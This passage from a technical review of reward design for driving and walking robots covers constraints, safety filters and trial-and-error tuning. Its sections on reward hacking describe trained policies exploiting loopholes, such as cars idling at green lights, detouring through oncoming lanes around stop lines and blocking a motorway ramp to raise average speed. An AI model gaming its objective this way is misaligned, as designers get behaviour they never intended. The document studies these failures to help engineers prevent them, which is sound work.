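Putting a dollar value on every outcome still leaves a lot to the designer's judgement. Caltrans lists carbon dioxide at $48 a ton in its California values and $0 in its federal values, because the federal guidance gives no figure. A car trained with the federal values would be rewarded for cutting emissions only through the fuel it saved. Neither list has a price for frightening a cyclist or for running a red light when nobody is near. The designer also needs a way to predict injuries from a simulated impact.

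Expressing rewards in money also doesn't guarantee a strict safety standard. If each kilometre of driving brings a net benefit of $1, a car that causes one minor injury every 43,000 km scores the same as a parked car. Any weighted sum that includes delays and injuries sets an exchange rate between them. Some people will object to any such rate, but expressing it in dollars at least lets other people check it.

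### Limiting how often violations occur

*Constrained learning* asks the designer for a different number. Instead of deciding how many points a crash should lose, the designer decides how often crashes may happen. The training problem is then

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the average return of policy π, J_C(π) is its average total *cost*, and d is the limit. If the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, J_C is the average number of crashes per trip. For 10 km trips and one crash per million kilometres, d is 0.00001. A designer can add more constraints, each with its own cost and limit.

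A common way to solve this problem combines the return and the constraint in one formula:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The number λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. Training improves the policy to raise L, then adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

where η is a small step size. If the car crashes more often than the limit allows, λ rises, and if it crashes less often, λ falls. The multiplier therefore acts as a crash penalty that adjusts itself. If it starts low, the car can learn to drive before the penalty becomes severe, much as in the second reply of Knox and colleagues.

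The final multiplier may also be far below 10 million, the penalty that made driving and parking equally good at one crash per million kilometres. The multiplier only has to be large enough for the best policy to meet the limit. If driving a little slower prevents most crashes, a much smaller penalty will be enough.

A constraint gives the car no reason to be safer than the limit requires. Once the car is well within the limit, λ falls to zero, and the car can take more risk if that earns more reward. The limit also applies to an average, so very safe driving in sunshine can offset frequent crashes in fog unless the designer sets a separate limit for fog.

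### Constraints on walking robots

The best evidence that constraints can replace penalties comes from *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023), which trained walking policies for six four-legged robots and the two-legged Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kg. The reward had only three terms, for following commands, low torque and smooth actions. Another 11 requirements became constraints. Some limit the probability of an event, such as a joint leaving its permitted range or a part of the body other than the feet touching the ground. Others limit an average, such as how fast the feet slide on the ground.

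Kim and colleagues avoided Lagrange multipliers because training with them is often unstable and sensitive to their starting values. They used a *logarithmic barrier* instead:

maximise J(π) + Σ log(dₖ − J_Cₖ(π)) / t

The index k identifies each constraint, and t, set to 100, controls how sharply the barrier rises. The push away from a limit is 1/(t × remaining margin). It is 0.01 at a margin of 1 and 1 at a margin of 0.01, so a constraint has little effect until the policy gets close to its limit. An untrained policy breaks many of the limits, which makes the logarithm undefined, so the team set a temporary limit just above the policy's current constraint value and tightened it as the policy improved.

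The team adjusted only the torque reward weight across the seven robots. The policies met all their limits in simulation. The team also recorded Raibo, one of the four-legged robots, walking outdoors for about 25 minutes. Its violation rates for joint angle, speed and torque were 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 percent, against a limit of 2.5 percent for each.

To test whether the settings carry over between robots, the team tuned two rewards for Raibo, one with 12 terms and one with three terms plus constraints. They then used each to train ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy. They changed no reward weights, except that the torque weight was automatically corrected for mass. ANYmal C followed commands about as well as Raibo when trained with the constraints. It did much worse with the 12-term reward, and its legs moved far from the intended pose because the penalty that had controlled this on Raibo was too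 weak on ANYmal C.

On Raibo, the policy trained with the 12-term reward followed commands more closely, with an error of 0.36 versus 0.50 for the constrained version. Most of the gap came from the shape of the tracking term. When the constrained version also used an exponential kernel, its error fell to 0.37.

Kim and colleagues also compared the tuning work on a simpler task, in which a robot had to trot forward. With two reward terms, the robot dragged parts of its body, slid its feet and did not trot. They fixed these problems first by adding penalties and adjusting their weights, then by adding constraints.

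| | Speed reward | Unwanted body contact | Foot slip | Mismatch with the trot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| After nine rounds of penalty tuning | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| After three constraint settings | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.024 |

The team had to raise the weight on body contact from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000 before the contact stopped. A weight of 10,000 on foot slip then reduced the speed reward to 0.78, so they lowered it to 1,000. When they instead limited slip to 0.1 m/s, the limit worked the first time. This is one example from researchers who favour constraints, and a more experienced tuner might have needed fewer than nine rounds, but it shows why a limit in metres per second is easier to choose than a weight with no physical meaning.

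Constraints still need some trial and error. In the main experiment, Kim and colleagues chose two of the limits by looking at training logs, and they set Atlas's hip range by watching online videos of the robot walking. Several of their constraints, including the prescribed gait and foot height, also guide how the robot walks. *LoComposition* (2026) uses constraints only for operating limits and relies on an energy term in the objective to determine the gait. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) keeps the penalties but adapts their weights during training, so the designer need not tune them by hand.

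### Ending the episode

A designer can also end the episode at a violation, so that the car or robot loses all its future reward. This needs no penalty weight, but the loss depends on when the violation happens. On the 10 km route, a crash after 1 km loses 90 points and a crash after 9.5 km loses 5. As with a multiplied score, the severity of the crash makes no difference. Termination alone also fails the first test, because a car that crashes halfway keeps its 50 points.

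When a robot has many constraints, ending the episode at every violation can prevent it from learning at all. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with more than 60 constraints. When any violation ended the episode, the robot earned zero reward, probably because an untrained robot is always violating at least one constraint.

Their solution is to take away only part of the future reward. For each constraint, they calculate

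δ = p_max × min(c / c_max, 1)

where c is the size of the violation, c_max is roughly the largest violation in recent training, and p_max is the largest share the robot can lose. The largest δ among all the constraints applies, and it reduces the current reward and all later ones by that share. For example, if p_max is 0.25 and the violation is half the recent maximum, the robot loses 12.5 percent of its future reward. If it repeats this for a second, at fifty steps a second, about 0.1 percent remains.

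For knee and body collisions and hard footfalls, p_max is 1 throughout training. For the other constraints, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25, so the robot can break them while it learns. When p_max was set to 1 for every constraint from the start, training again produced zero reward.

In simulation on flat ground, a robot trained with Chane-Sane and colleagues' method exceeded its torque limit 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the team's version of an existing constrained learning method. The robot trained with their method also earned more tracking reward. The real robot then attempted stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. The team compared two versions of its method, one that used an ordinary reward for following the commanded velocity and one that constrained the velocity error.

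| Velocity tracking | Obstacles crossed | Sideways stairs crossed | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a reward | 79.4% | 42.5% | 0.5% |
| As a constraint | 90.6% | 85.0% | 1.7% |

The first version often would not walk sideways on the stairs. Turning progress into a constraint got the robot moving but also made it break the torque limit more often. Even with constraints, the designers therefore still had to choose how much safety to trade for progress.

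*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies constraints to a reward for human-like walking. The original reward had four weights, which its designers found only through an extensive search.

### Ranking the rules

With a strict ranking, the designer doesn't have to decide how much progress is worth a collision. The ranking might put collisions first, traffic law second and progress third. During training, the policy with fewer collisions ranks higher, and the next rule matters only if two policies tie, so no amount of progress can make up for an extra collision.

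Taken literally, this ranking would always keep the car parked, because every trip carries some risk and a parked car causes almost none. The designer has to add a tolerance, for instance by treating all policies with fewer than one crash per million kilometres as equally safe. The top rule then works exactly like a constraint whose limit the designer has to choose. The designer also has to judge how to order the rules. If traffic law always ranks above progress, a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry may never cross a solid line to get past.

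Robot engineers use a related technique called hierarchical optimisation, which optimises lower-ranked goals only among solutions that satisfy the higher-ranked ones. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) uses it to impose constraints on a legged robot. Engineers can set different constraints for training and for the finished robot, then adjust the robot's behaviour within them. According to the paper, learned walking controllers still rarely use constraints.

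### Filtering unsafe actions

The methods described so far let a simulated robot make mistakes, then lower its score. A *safety filter* instead checks each action before the robot takes it and replaces any that are unsafe. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) used a filter during training, then tested whether the robot still needed it.

The filter relies on a *control barrier function* h, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. For obstacle avoidance, h is the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle. The filter requires

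∇h · v ≥ −αh

where v is the robot's velocity, ∇h points directly away from the obstacle, and α is a constant. The robot may therefore approach an obstacle only at a speed proportional to the remaining gap. If α is 1 per second, it can approach at 2 m/s from 2 metres away but only at 0.5 m/s from half a metre. When the policy proposes a faster approach, the filter substitutes the closest velocity that meets the condition.

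A robot trained only with a filter can come to depend on it, because it never experiences the results of its bad choices. Yang and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows with the size of the violation and with the difference between the proposed and filtered velocities. They tested each combination in 1,000 random two-dimensional scenes, where a simulated agent had to reach a goal without hitting anything.

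| Training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

With its filter removed, the filter-only policy did worse than a policy trained with neither addition, only the task's ordinary 1-point penalties for hitting an obstacle or a wall. Nearly all of the benefit with the filter off came from the added penalty. Adding the filter to training as well raised success by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The filter helped more when random disturbances affected the agent's movements. In that test, the policy trained with both succeeded 91.7 percent of the time, compared with 87.6 percent for the penalty alone. The filter also prevented collisions during training, which would matter a lot on a physical robot.

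With the penalty, the designer must again choose weights. The penalty's weight was 100, while progress toward the goal could earn at most 20 points a step. Even the combined policy failed in 7.3 percent of scenes without the filter, compared with 1 percent with it.

The team also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid this way. Without a filter, the real robot steered around obstacles even when following the operator's command would have caused a collision. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high, which a policy trained without the safety changes could not do. Yang and colleagues report no success rates for the physical robot. The stair training also changed the foot-height reward and penalised force on the swinging foot, so the filter may not explain the difference.

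In theory, a robot that starts in a safe state and always meets the barrier condition stays safe. This guarantee holds only if the model is accurate and the filter stays on. *HULK* (2026) uses the same approach to train humanoids for forceful tasks, but removes the filter from the finished robot and states that the guarantee no longer applies.

For a car, the barrier function must also include braking distance. The obstacle filter assumes the robot can change its velocity almost at once, which is reasonable at walking pace. A car travelling at 90 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² needs 52 metres to stop, so a filter based only on the distance to the obstacle could intervene too late. The filter must also account for other vehicles' movements, and it cannot protect a cyclist whom the car's sensors have not detected.

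## How do trained driving systems exploit gaps in a reward?

When a trained car behaves badly, the engineer needs to know whether the bad behaviour earned more reward than good behaviour would have. To check this, Knox and colleagues propose taking a recorded drive that contains the unwanted behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculating the return of both versions. If the worse drive has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole, like the one that led a simulated bicycle to ride in circles.

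### Waiting at green lights

The Roach reward sets the target speed at a red light to zero, so a car stopped there earns the full speed reward with no risk of a collision. Jaeger and colleagues found that policies trained on this reward sometimes learned to stay stopped at green lights too. Traffic lights in CARLA often have long red phases and short green ones, so a car that waits through the green soon earns the full reward again.

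Suppose a light is green for 10 seconds and then red for 30. The target speed on the open road is 6 m/s, the highest that Roach's reward encourages. Suppose the speed reward is 1 point per second at the target speed and falls linearly to 0 when the car's speed differs from the target by 6 m/s. The table compares a car that waits with cars that set off at once and meet no other light.

| Behaviour over 40 seconds | Speed points |
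|---|---|
| Drives at 6 m/s | 40 |
| Drives at 5 m/s | 33 |
| Waits through the green, then the red | 30 |
| Drives at 4 m/s | 27 |

With these invented numbers, waiting earns more than driving for any car that averages less than 4.5 m/s. Early in training, the risk of a crash lowers the expected reward for driving off even further. The result of the corrected-drive test therefore depends on how well the corrected car drives, because a perfect driver would earn more by leaving and a poor one would not.

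Jaeger and colleagues show a policy waiting at a green light after about 2 million training steps. In many training runs, the policy later stopped doing this, but the finished policies still slowed down as they approached green lights. In one example, the car slows from 4 to 3 m/s near the light and speeds up to 5 m/s after passing it. They suspect slowing down gave the car a better chance of meeting the next red light.

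Published results can hide this behaviour. In *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021), which introduced Roach, the policy completed 100 percent of its route distance in busy traffic and never got blocked. Those results came from the best saved policy across all training runs, so they would not have included a run that had learned to wait. The benchmark was also easier than the one Jaeger and colleagues used.

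To stop cars from waiting at green lights, CaRL uses a route-completion reward, which gives a waiting car nothing. The paper reports two main failures for the finished policy, missed motorway exits and crashes with cars that run red lights. Waiting at green lights is not one of them, but the paper does not test separately whether the new reward stopped it.

### Driving around a red light

In the Tartu study, published in August 2026, self-play cars lose up to 1 point if any part of the car touches a stop line while its light is red. Each line covers only the lane that enters the junction. Sisask and colleagues tested their Transformer policy in CARLA and reviewed 110 red-light violations. In about 16 percent of them, the car drove around the line in the oncoming lane and crossed the junction without a penalty.

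The reward only weakly discourages driving against traffic. At the highest penalty weight, a car facing directly against its lane's direction loses 0.025 points every tenth of a second, or about 0.25 points per second, which is as much as it gains by reaching one waypoint. Half of the cars in training had a weight at least ten times smaller, so they lost at most about 0.025 points per second. A detour through the oncoming lane raises the return if reaching the next waypoints sooner adds more than the penalty subtracts. The cars still took this detour in the CARLA tests, where every penalty weight was at its maximum.

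Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, but they have not tested it. A car that enters on green may still be in the junction when the light changes, and it should keep going, so the simulator would have to record the colour of the light when each car entered. Extending the stop line across the whole road would be simpler, but it would penalise cars leaving the junction in the other direction.

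In the other 84 percent of violations, the car crossed the stop line legally, and the light turned red before it was fully inside the junction. CARLA counts this as a violation, but the training rule does not.

A designer who wants a high CARLA score should train with CARLA's rule. Sisask and colleagues want their system to drive in Tartu, so they need whichever rule matches the local law, even if the benchmark score stays low.

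On CARLA's test routes, the Transformer's rate of red-light violations was 2.20, compared with 0.01 for Gigaflow, and the gap remains unexplained. As far as Sisask and colleagues know, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights and penalised red-light crossings in much the same way. If so, the training rule alone cannot account for the violations. Gigaflow trained on CARLA-style maps and used a network about ten times larger, but nobody has tested whether either difference contributes to the gap.

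### Stop signs and pedestrians

CARLA requires a full stop at stop signs, but the Tartu reward treats every stop sign as a yield sign. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations, and the table shows how each group of violations would be classified under a yield rule.

| Share of violations | What the car did | Would it break a yield rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | Drove on when it had no vehicle to yield to | No |
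| 24% | Stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the stop sign | No |
| 14% | Did not stop, and created a dangerous situation | Yes |

The first two groups, 86 percent of the total, come from that difference in rules. A corrected car that made a full stop would earn slightly less in training. If it spent three seconds below 2.5 m/s, it would lose 0.0075 points of the reward for moving and reach its next waypoint later. Stopping earns no reward, so even this small loss favours driving on.

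The dangerous 14 percent are harder to explain, because the reward does penalise collisions. One likely reason is that the cars trained with cooperative drivers. In the 63 staged encounters on the Tartu map, the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road 59 percent of the time, and no cars collided. If other drivers often give way, a car on a side road can pull out without stopping and usually avoid a collision. CARLA's traffic gives way less readily, and two of the Transformer's 15 collisions with vehicles there happened because it did not yield at a four-way stop.

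The policy was also inconsistent at crosswalks, which the reward had no term for either. In 64 scenarios with a pedestrian waiting to cross, the car stopped 39 percent of the time. When the pedestrian was already walking, the car stopped 14 percent of the time, passed behind the pedestrian 71 percent of the time and drove across in front 15 percent of the time. The collision penalty trained the car to avoid hitting people, but not to let them cross first. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving past a waiting pedestrian.

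### Blocking the motorway entrance

For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt deliberately wrote nine flawed rewards, four of them for traffic. They trained policies of different sizes on each one, then scored the results with a second reward that represented what the designer wanted. In the traffic tasks, that was short commutes and gentle acceleration.

A trained policy controlled the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers. It received the position and speed of each car it controlled and of the vehicles directly ahead and behind. In one road layout, cars merged onto a motorway from an entrance ramp. In another, four lanes narrowed to two and then one.

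| Flaw in the written reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

When the reward was average speed, small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the motorway traffic. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Suppose 18 cars are on the motorway and two are on the ramp. If the two merge, all 20 travel at 22 m/s. If they stay on the ramp, the other 18 travel at 25 m/s, and the average over all 20 is 22.5 m/s. Blocking the ramp therefore earns a slightly higher reward, even though two cars never arrive.

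The true reward fell for five of the nine flawed rewards, and in four of these cases it fell suddenly as the network grew. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes *phase transitions*. Because of them, a reward that seems fine when a designer tests it on a small network may fail on a larger one. In a traffic task with the network size held fixed, letting the policy choose its acceleration more precisely also lowered the true reward, while the written reward stayed about the same.

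Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. On the blocked-ramp task, the best of three detectors rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 71 percent of the time. The other two did so 53 and 55 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

These experiments do not show that larger networks are always worse. Four of the nine flawed rewards caused no harm at any network size tested, and the trusted network for the blocked-ramp task had a single hidden layer of just four units. In preliminary experiments for the Tartu study, network size made little difference to how well the cars drove.

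### Later tests on the merge

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reproduced the blocked ramp and tried to prevent it without correcting the reward. They started from a *base policy* that imitates ordinary human driving. Under this policy, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed looks like a sensible reward. This correlation no longer holds when a car does something human drivers almost never do, such as stopping on the ramp indefinitely.

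Their method therefore subtracts a penalty for unusual behaviour:

J(π) − λ√χ²(π, base)

Here J(π) is the policy's average return under the written reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The χ² term measures how much the policy's situations and actions differ from those of the base policy. It grows quickly when the policy often does things the base policy rarely does. The table gives the true reward in thousands, based on total commute time. Values closer to zero are better.

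| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Human-like base policy, no further training | −2.28 |
| Average speed with the penalty | −1.15 |
| The true reward itself | −0.93 |

The penalty prevented the blockade and gave better traffic flow than the base policy. However, Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to pick which of the penalty strengths they tried to report, and a designer who knew the true reward would train on it instead.

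Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that this method still relies on one written reward. They instead train the policy to do well on the least favourable of all rewards that correlate with the written one to a chosen degree under ordinary behaviour. Across five test environments, this gave better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. That comparison favours the new method, which is trained for worst-case return, but Liu and colleagues also report higher average returns across a wide range of correlations.

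A third approach corrects the reward itself. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) compare drives by the trained policy with drives by a reference policy. A network learns from these comparisons what to add to or subtract from the written reward, mainly by lowering the reward for behaviour that loses. On the merge task, after two corrections, the method did about as well as learning a whole reward from comparisons, but it outperformed that approach in the study's other environments. The true reward determined which drive was better, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work with human judges.

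### Four causes of bad behaviour

The corrected-drive test helps to separate four causes that can look alike on video.

| Cause | Return of the corrected drive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong measure | Lower, because the formula measures something other than the goal | Blocking the ramp to raise average speed |
| Missing attribute | About the same or slightly lower, because no term rewards the correction | Driving past a waiting pedestrian |
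| Different rules in training and testing | Often slightly lower, but the drive was correct under the training rule | Being caught by a light that turns red after the stop line |
| Local optimum | Higher, but the policy has not learned the better behaviour | Staying parked under the Roach reward with large mini-batches |

The oncoming-lane detour belongs in the first row, because the formula detects contact with a painted line, while the designer cares about whether the car enters the junction on red. A wrong weight has the same effect on the test as a wrong measure. The stop-sign violations belong in both the second and third rows, because the designers deliberately left out a penalty for not stopping, and they wanted the cars to yield but had no formula for it.

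In the fourth row, the reward ranks the two drives correctly, so the designer may need to change the training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a theoretical study of rewards for policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO, makes a similar distinction. A bad result can lead to reward hacking if it scores higher than the best result, but can delay learning if it scores between the policy's current average and the best result. A parked car under the Roach reward is an example of the second case, because it scores better than a car that keeps crashing and worse than one that drives well.

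Rewriting the reward can still help with a local optimum, as it did for CaRL, by removing the points a car gets for not moving. Waiting at green lights can fit either the first or the fourth cause, depending on the policy. It is a local optimum if the policy could learn to drive at the target speed, but it may be the best way to earn reward if the policy will always drive well below that speed.

The test has practical limits. Other vehicles would have reacted differently to the corrected drive, so the engineer has to simulate it again. The engineer also needs the average return over many attempts, because a single drive can miss a risk such as a one-in-five chance of crashing after setting off. Some failures have nothing to do with the reward. In another benchmark, Sisask and colleagues attributed 20 percent of the 56 failures they reviewed to vehicles that suddenly appeared in front of or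 inside the car.

### Is "hacking" the right word?

Knox and colleagues object that the term "reward hacking" blames the learner for a flaw in the formula, and the way PPO works supports their objection. Early in training, a Tartu car might have drifted into the oncoming lane at a red light by chance, passed the stop line without a penalty and reached its next waypoint sooner. PPO would then have made that manoeuvre more likely. No step in this process requires the network to represent the rule or its purpose. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise argues that optimisation in general can exploit a flaw in a scoring method without any understanding of it.

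Saying that the car cheated can also mislead engineers. They may look for a better learning algorithm, but a better algorithm would probably find the gap in the stop-line rule sooner. Knox and colleagues prefer the term *loophole*, which places the fault in the rule.

Researchers now usually call this behaviour "reward hacking". Laidlaw and colleagues define it without assigning blame: reward hacking occurs when training on a plausible reward produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. The blocked ramp clearly meets this definition, but slowing down before a green light might not if the car still drives better overall than the base policy.

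Sisask and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" only for the 16 percent of red-light violations in which the car drove around the stop line. Attributing all 110 violations to reward hacking would have overstated the problem about sixfold, and fixing the stop line would have left most of the violations in place.

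## Can a reward be trusted when it was tuned by trial and error?

A designer who finds a loophole usually changes the reward and trains again. Most rewards for robots and cars were designed this way. The designer writes a weighted sum, trains a policy on it, watches the policy, changes a weight or adds a term, and repeats until the behaviour looks right. Of the driving teams whose papers Knox and colleagues reviewed, eight explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had followed some version of this cycle. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92 percent had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

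### Changing the problem to suit the solution

A reward function is supposed to define the problem that the learning algorithm solves. Suppose a simulated car stays parked, so the designer halves the collision penalty and the car starts to drive. The designer has fixed a learning difficulty by declaring collisions half as serious, although they are as serious as before. Knox and colleagues object to tuning rewards by trial and error for this reason, and they also expect it to cause practical harm.

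A tuned reward may work only under the conditions it was tuned in, such as the learning algorithm and the length of the training runs. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually test candidate rewards in short runs and then train on the chosen one for longer. The longer training can produce a policy that exploits loopholes the short runs did not reveal.

Tuning a reward by trial and error also biases comparisons between algorithms. If a team tunes a reward with PPO and then tests a rival algorithm on it, PPO has an advantage. Booth and colleagues describe the same problem in studies that remove one component of an algorithm to measure its value. If the designer tuned the reward with that component in place, removing it may lower performance even if the component has no general value.

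Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may tune a shaping reward if it is separate from the task reward, because the hints it gives are part of the solution. A designer may also correct the task reward after learning something new about the task. For example, someone who watches a robot stamp across a floor may realise that the noise matters to the people downstairs and add a penalty for it.

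### One small task, 5,196 rewards

Booth and colleagues tested these worries on *Hungry Thirsty*, a simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent can move, eat or drink, and it becomes thirsty with 10 percent probability. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes hungry again on any step when it does not eat. The score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry.

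A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. The plain task reward gives 1 whenever the agent is fed and 0 otherwise. Booth and colleagues tried nine values for each number and dropped combinations that obviously rewarded staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each one with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state. Then they changed one setting, trained again and compared the two rankings of the reward functions.

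They also compared Q-learning with three newer algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN, on 107 reward functions written by human experts. In the table, 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What changed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |
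| PPO to A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 0.13 |
| PPO to DDQN | −0.04 |

The other three pairs of algorithms had correlations between −0.08 and −0.01, so knowing which rewards worked best in one setup barely helped predict which would work best in another.

The discount factor results are the least surprising, because with a discount factor of 0.5, a meal nine steps away counts for only 0.2 percent of its value. The learning rate only controls how far each update moves the agent's estimates, yet changing it altered the ranking just as much.

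Some of the scrambling is probably noise, since each score is an average of only ten runs. Booth and colleagues picked out one reward function as an extreme case. It kept agents fed for 46 steps per episode with DDQN and almost none with A2C. In 30 new runs, the figures were about 28 and 3, a smaller difference but still far too large to be chance. In a similar retest with 1,000 runs, agents trained on another function were fed for roughly 43 to 51 steps per episode with a discount factor of 0.8, and for 2 to 10 steps with 0.99.

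For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 functions was the plain task reward. All the experts' additional hints made it worse.

### What thirty experts did

The experts were 30 researchers and advanced students from four American universities. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 struggled on a 6-by-6 grid, so Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 a 4-by-4 grid.

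Almost all the experts (97 percent) added hints, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain task reward. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward directly, which ruled out a poor learning algorithm as the cause of any failure. The rewards led to the right behaviour in 83 percent of cases when food and water were in adjacent corners, but in only 47 percent when they were in opposite corners.

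The most common mistake, which 83 percent of the experts made at some point, was to rate how good each state is in isolation. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. Each number looks reasonable, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

Adding up the rewards explains why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. The agent has a 39 percent chance of getting there without becoming thirsty. If it succeeds, it earns about 2.7 points on the way and at most about 10 points from eating before it becomes thirsty, then loses 9 points on the walk back. The trip earns less than 4 points over some 28 steps, while staying at the water earns about 5 in the same time. Only 30 percent of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate.

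Booth and colleagues also concluded that 15 of 22 experts (68 percent) had overfitted their rewards. All 22 had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layout. An expert counted as overfitting if a function they had rejected beat their final choice by a margin of four fed steps per episode with PPO, A2C or DDQN. One expert rejected a function that scored about 28 fed steps with DDQN and submitted one that scored 0.2.

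This test is harsh because it ignores the algorithm and settings the expert chose. An expert whose reward worked well with that setup had done what the study asked. The overfitting does harm when someone else reuses the reward or uses it to compare algorithms.

Hungry Thirsty is a toy problem, and results from larger systems are mixed. In Jaeger and colleagues' driving experiments, the Roach reward beat the simpler one with small mini-batches but lost to it by 36 points with large ones. In *Bridging the Gap*, however, soft actor-critic learned well from walking rewards that designers had written for PPO. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, found that the best reward and the best algorithm settings often depend on each other, and they recommend tuning both together. That should produce a better policy, but the resulting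 reward may be even more specific to one setup.

### Rewards that fit the traffic or the benchmark

A designer who tunes a reward by watching a policy also depends on which situations the policy is tested in. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) built BehaviorBench, a set of driving tests, to find out how much the surrounding traffic matters. They trained policies through self-play for 100 billion steps, then tested them in 1,000 crowded scenes. The other cars were either copies of the policy or followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of rules for staying in lane and keeping a distance from the car ahead.

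With a simple reward for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, the policy had almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself. Among the rule-based cars, its collision rate was about ten times higher and did not fall steadily with more training. The gap was even wider with a detailed reward that added terms such as comfort and lane position. That reward also had a collision penalty six times as large, so it is unclear whether the extra terms or the new weights widened the gap. In either case, a designer who watched only self-play would have missed most of the collisions. Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's randomised reward weights with narrowing this kind of gap, though this required very long training.

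They also question the standard test. The rule-based planner PDM considers 15 ways of following its lane at different speeds, assumes other vehicles will keep their current velocity for four seconds, and picks the option with the best score. It cannot change lanes. The table compares it with self-play policies trained on the simple reward, with rule-based cars as traffic in every test.

| | nuPlan | 1,000 random scenes | 1,000 crowded scenes |
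|---|---|---|---|
| PDM | 92.1 | 63.9 | 24.1 |
| Self-play policy | 67.2 | 58.1 | 45.1 |

The nuPlan column uses a different scoring formula and a policy trained on nuPlan's maps, so only the other two columns are directly comparable. The crowded scenes also disadvantage PDM, because the selection favoured scenes where the car has to turn or change lanes. But on nuPlan, a planner that cannot change lanes beat several learned planners, including the version of CaRL that scored 90.6. A high nuPlan score is therefore weak evidence of how well a car negotiates with other drivers.

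The self-play policy made slightly more progress than PDM on nuPlan. It lost most of its points on comfort and time to collision, which its reward did not measure. A designer who tuned the reward by nuPlan score would add those two terms and see the score improve a lot, but would not learn whether the car could merge into dense traffic. BehaviorBench is also incomplete, since its simulator does not yet include traffic lights or stop signs.

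Walking benchmarks have a similar weakness. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined policies for HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also scripted two movements, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, which scored about as well. A designer who selects rewards by this benchmark's score could therefore choose one that trains a robot to rock in place.

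Testing a reward in more situations helps only if one of them exposes the problem. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) used a computer search instead of hand tuning to find the best reward, then added a free "reset" action that had not existed during the search. An agent trained on the chosen reward with this action available did worse than one trained with PPO on the task reward alone.

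### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse reward design*, the method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested in their lava example, can be written as a formula. The machine assumes that the written weights w̃ produce good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind, and asks which true weights w would make that likely:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ̃)

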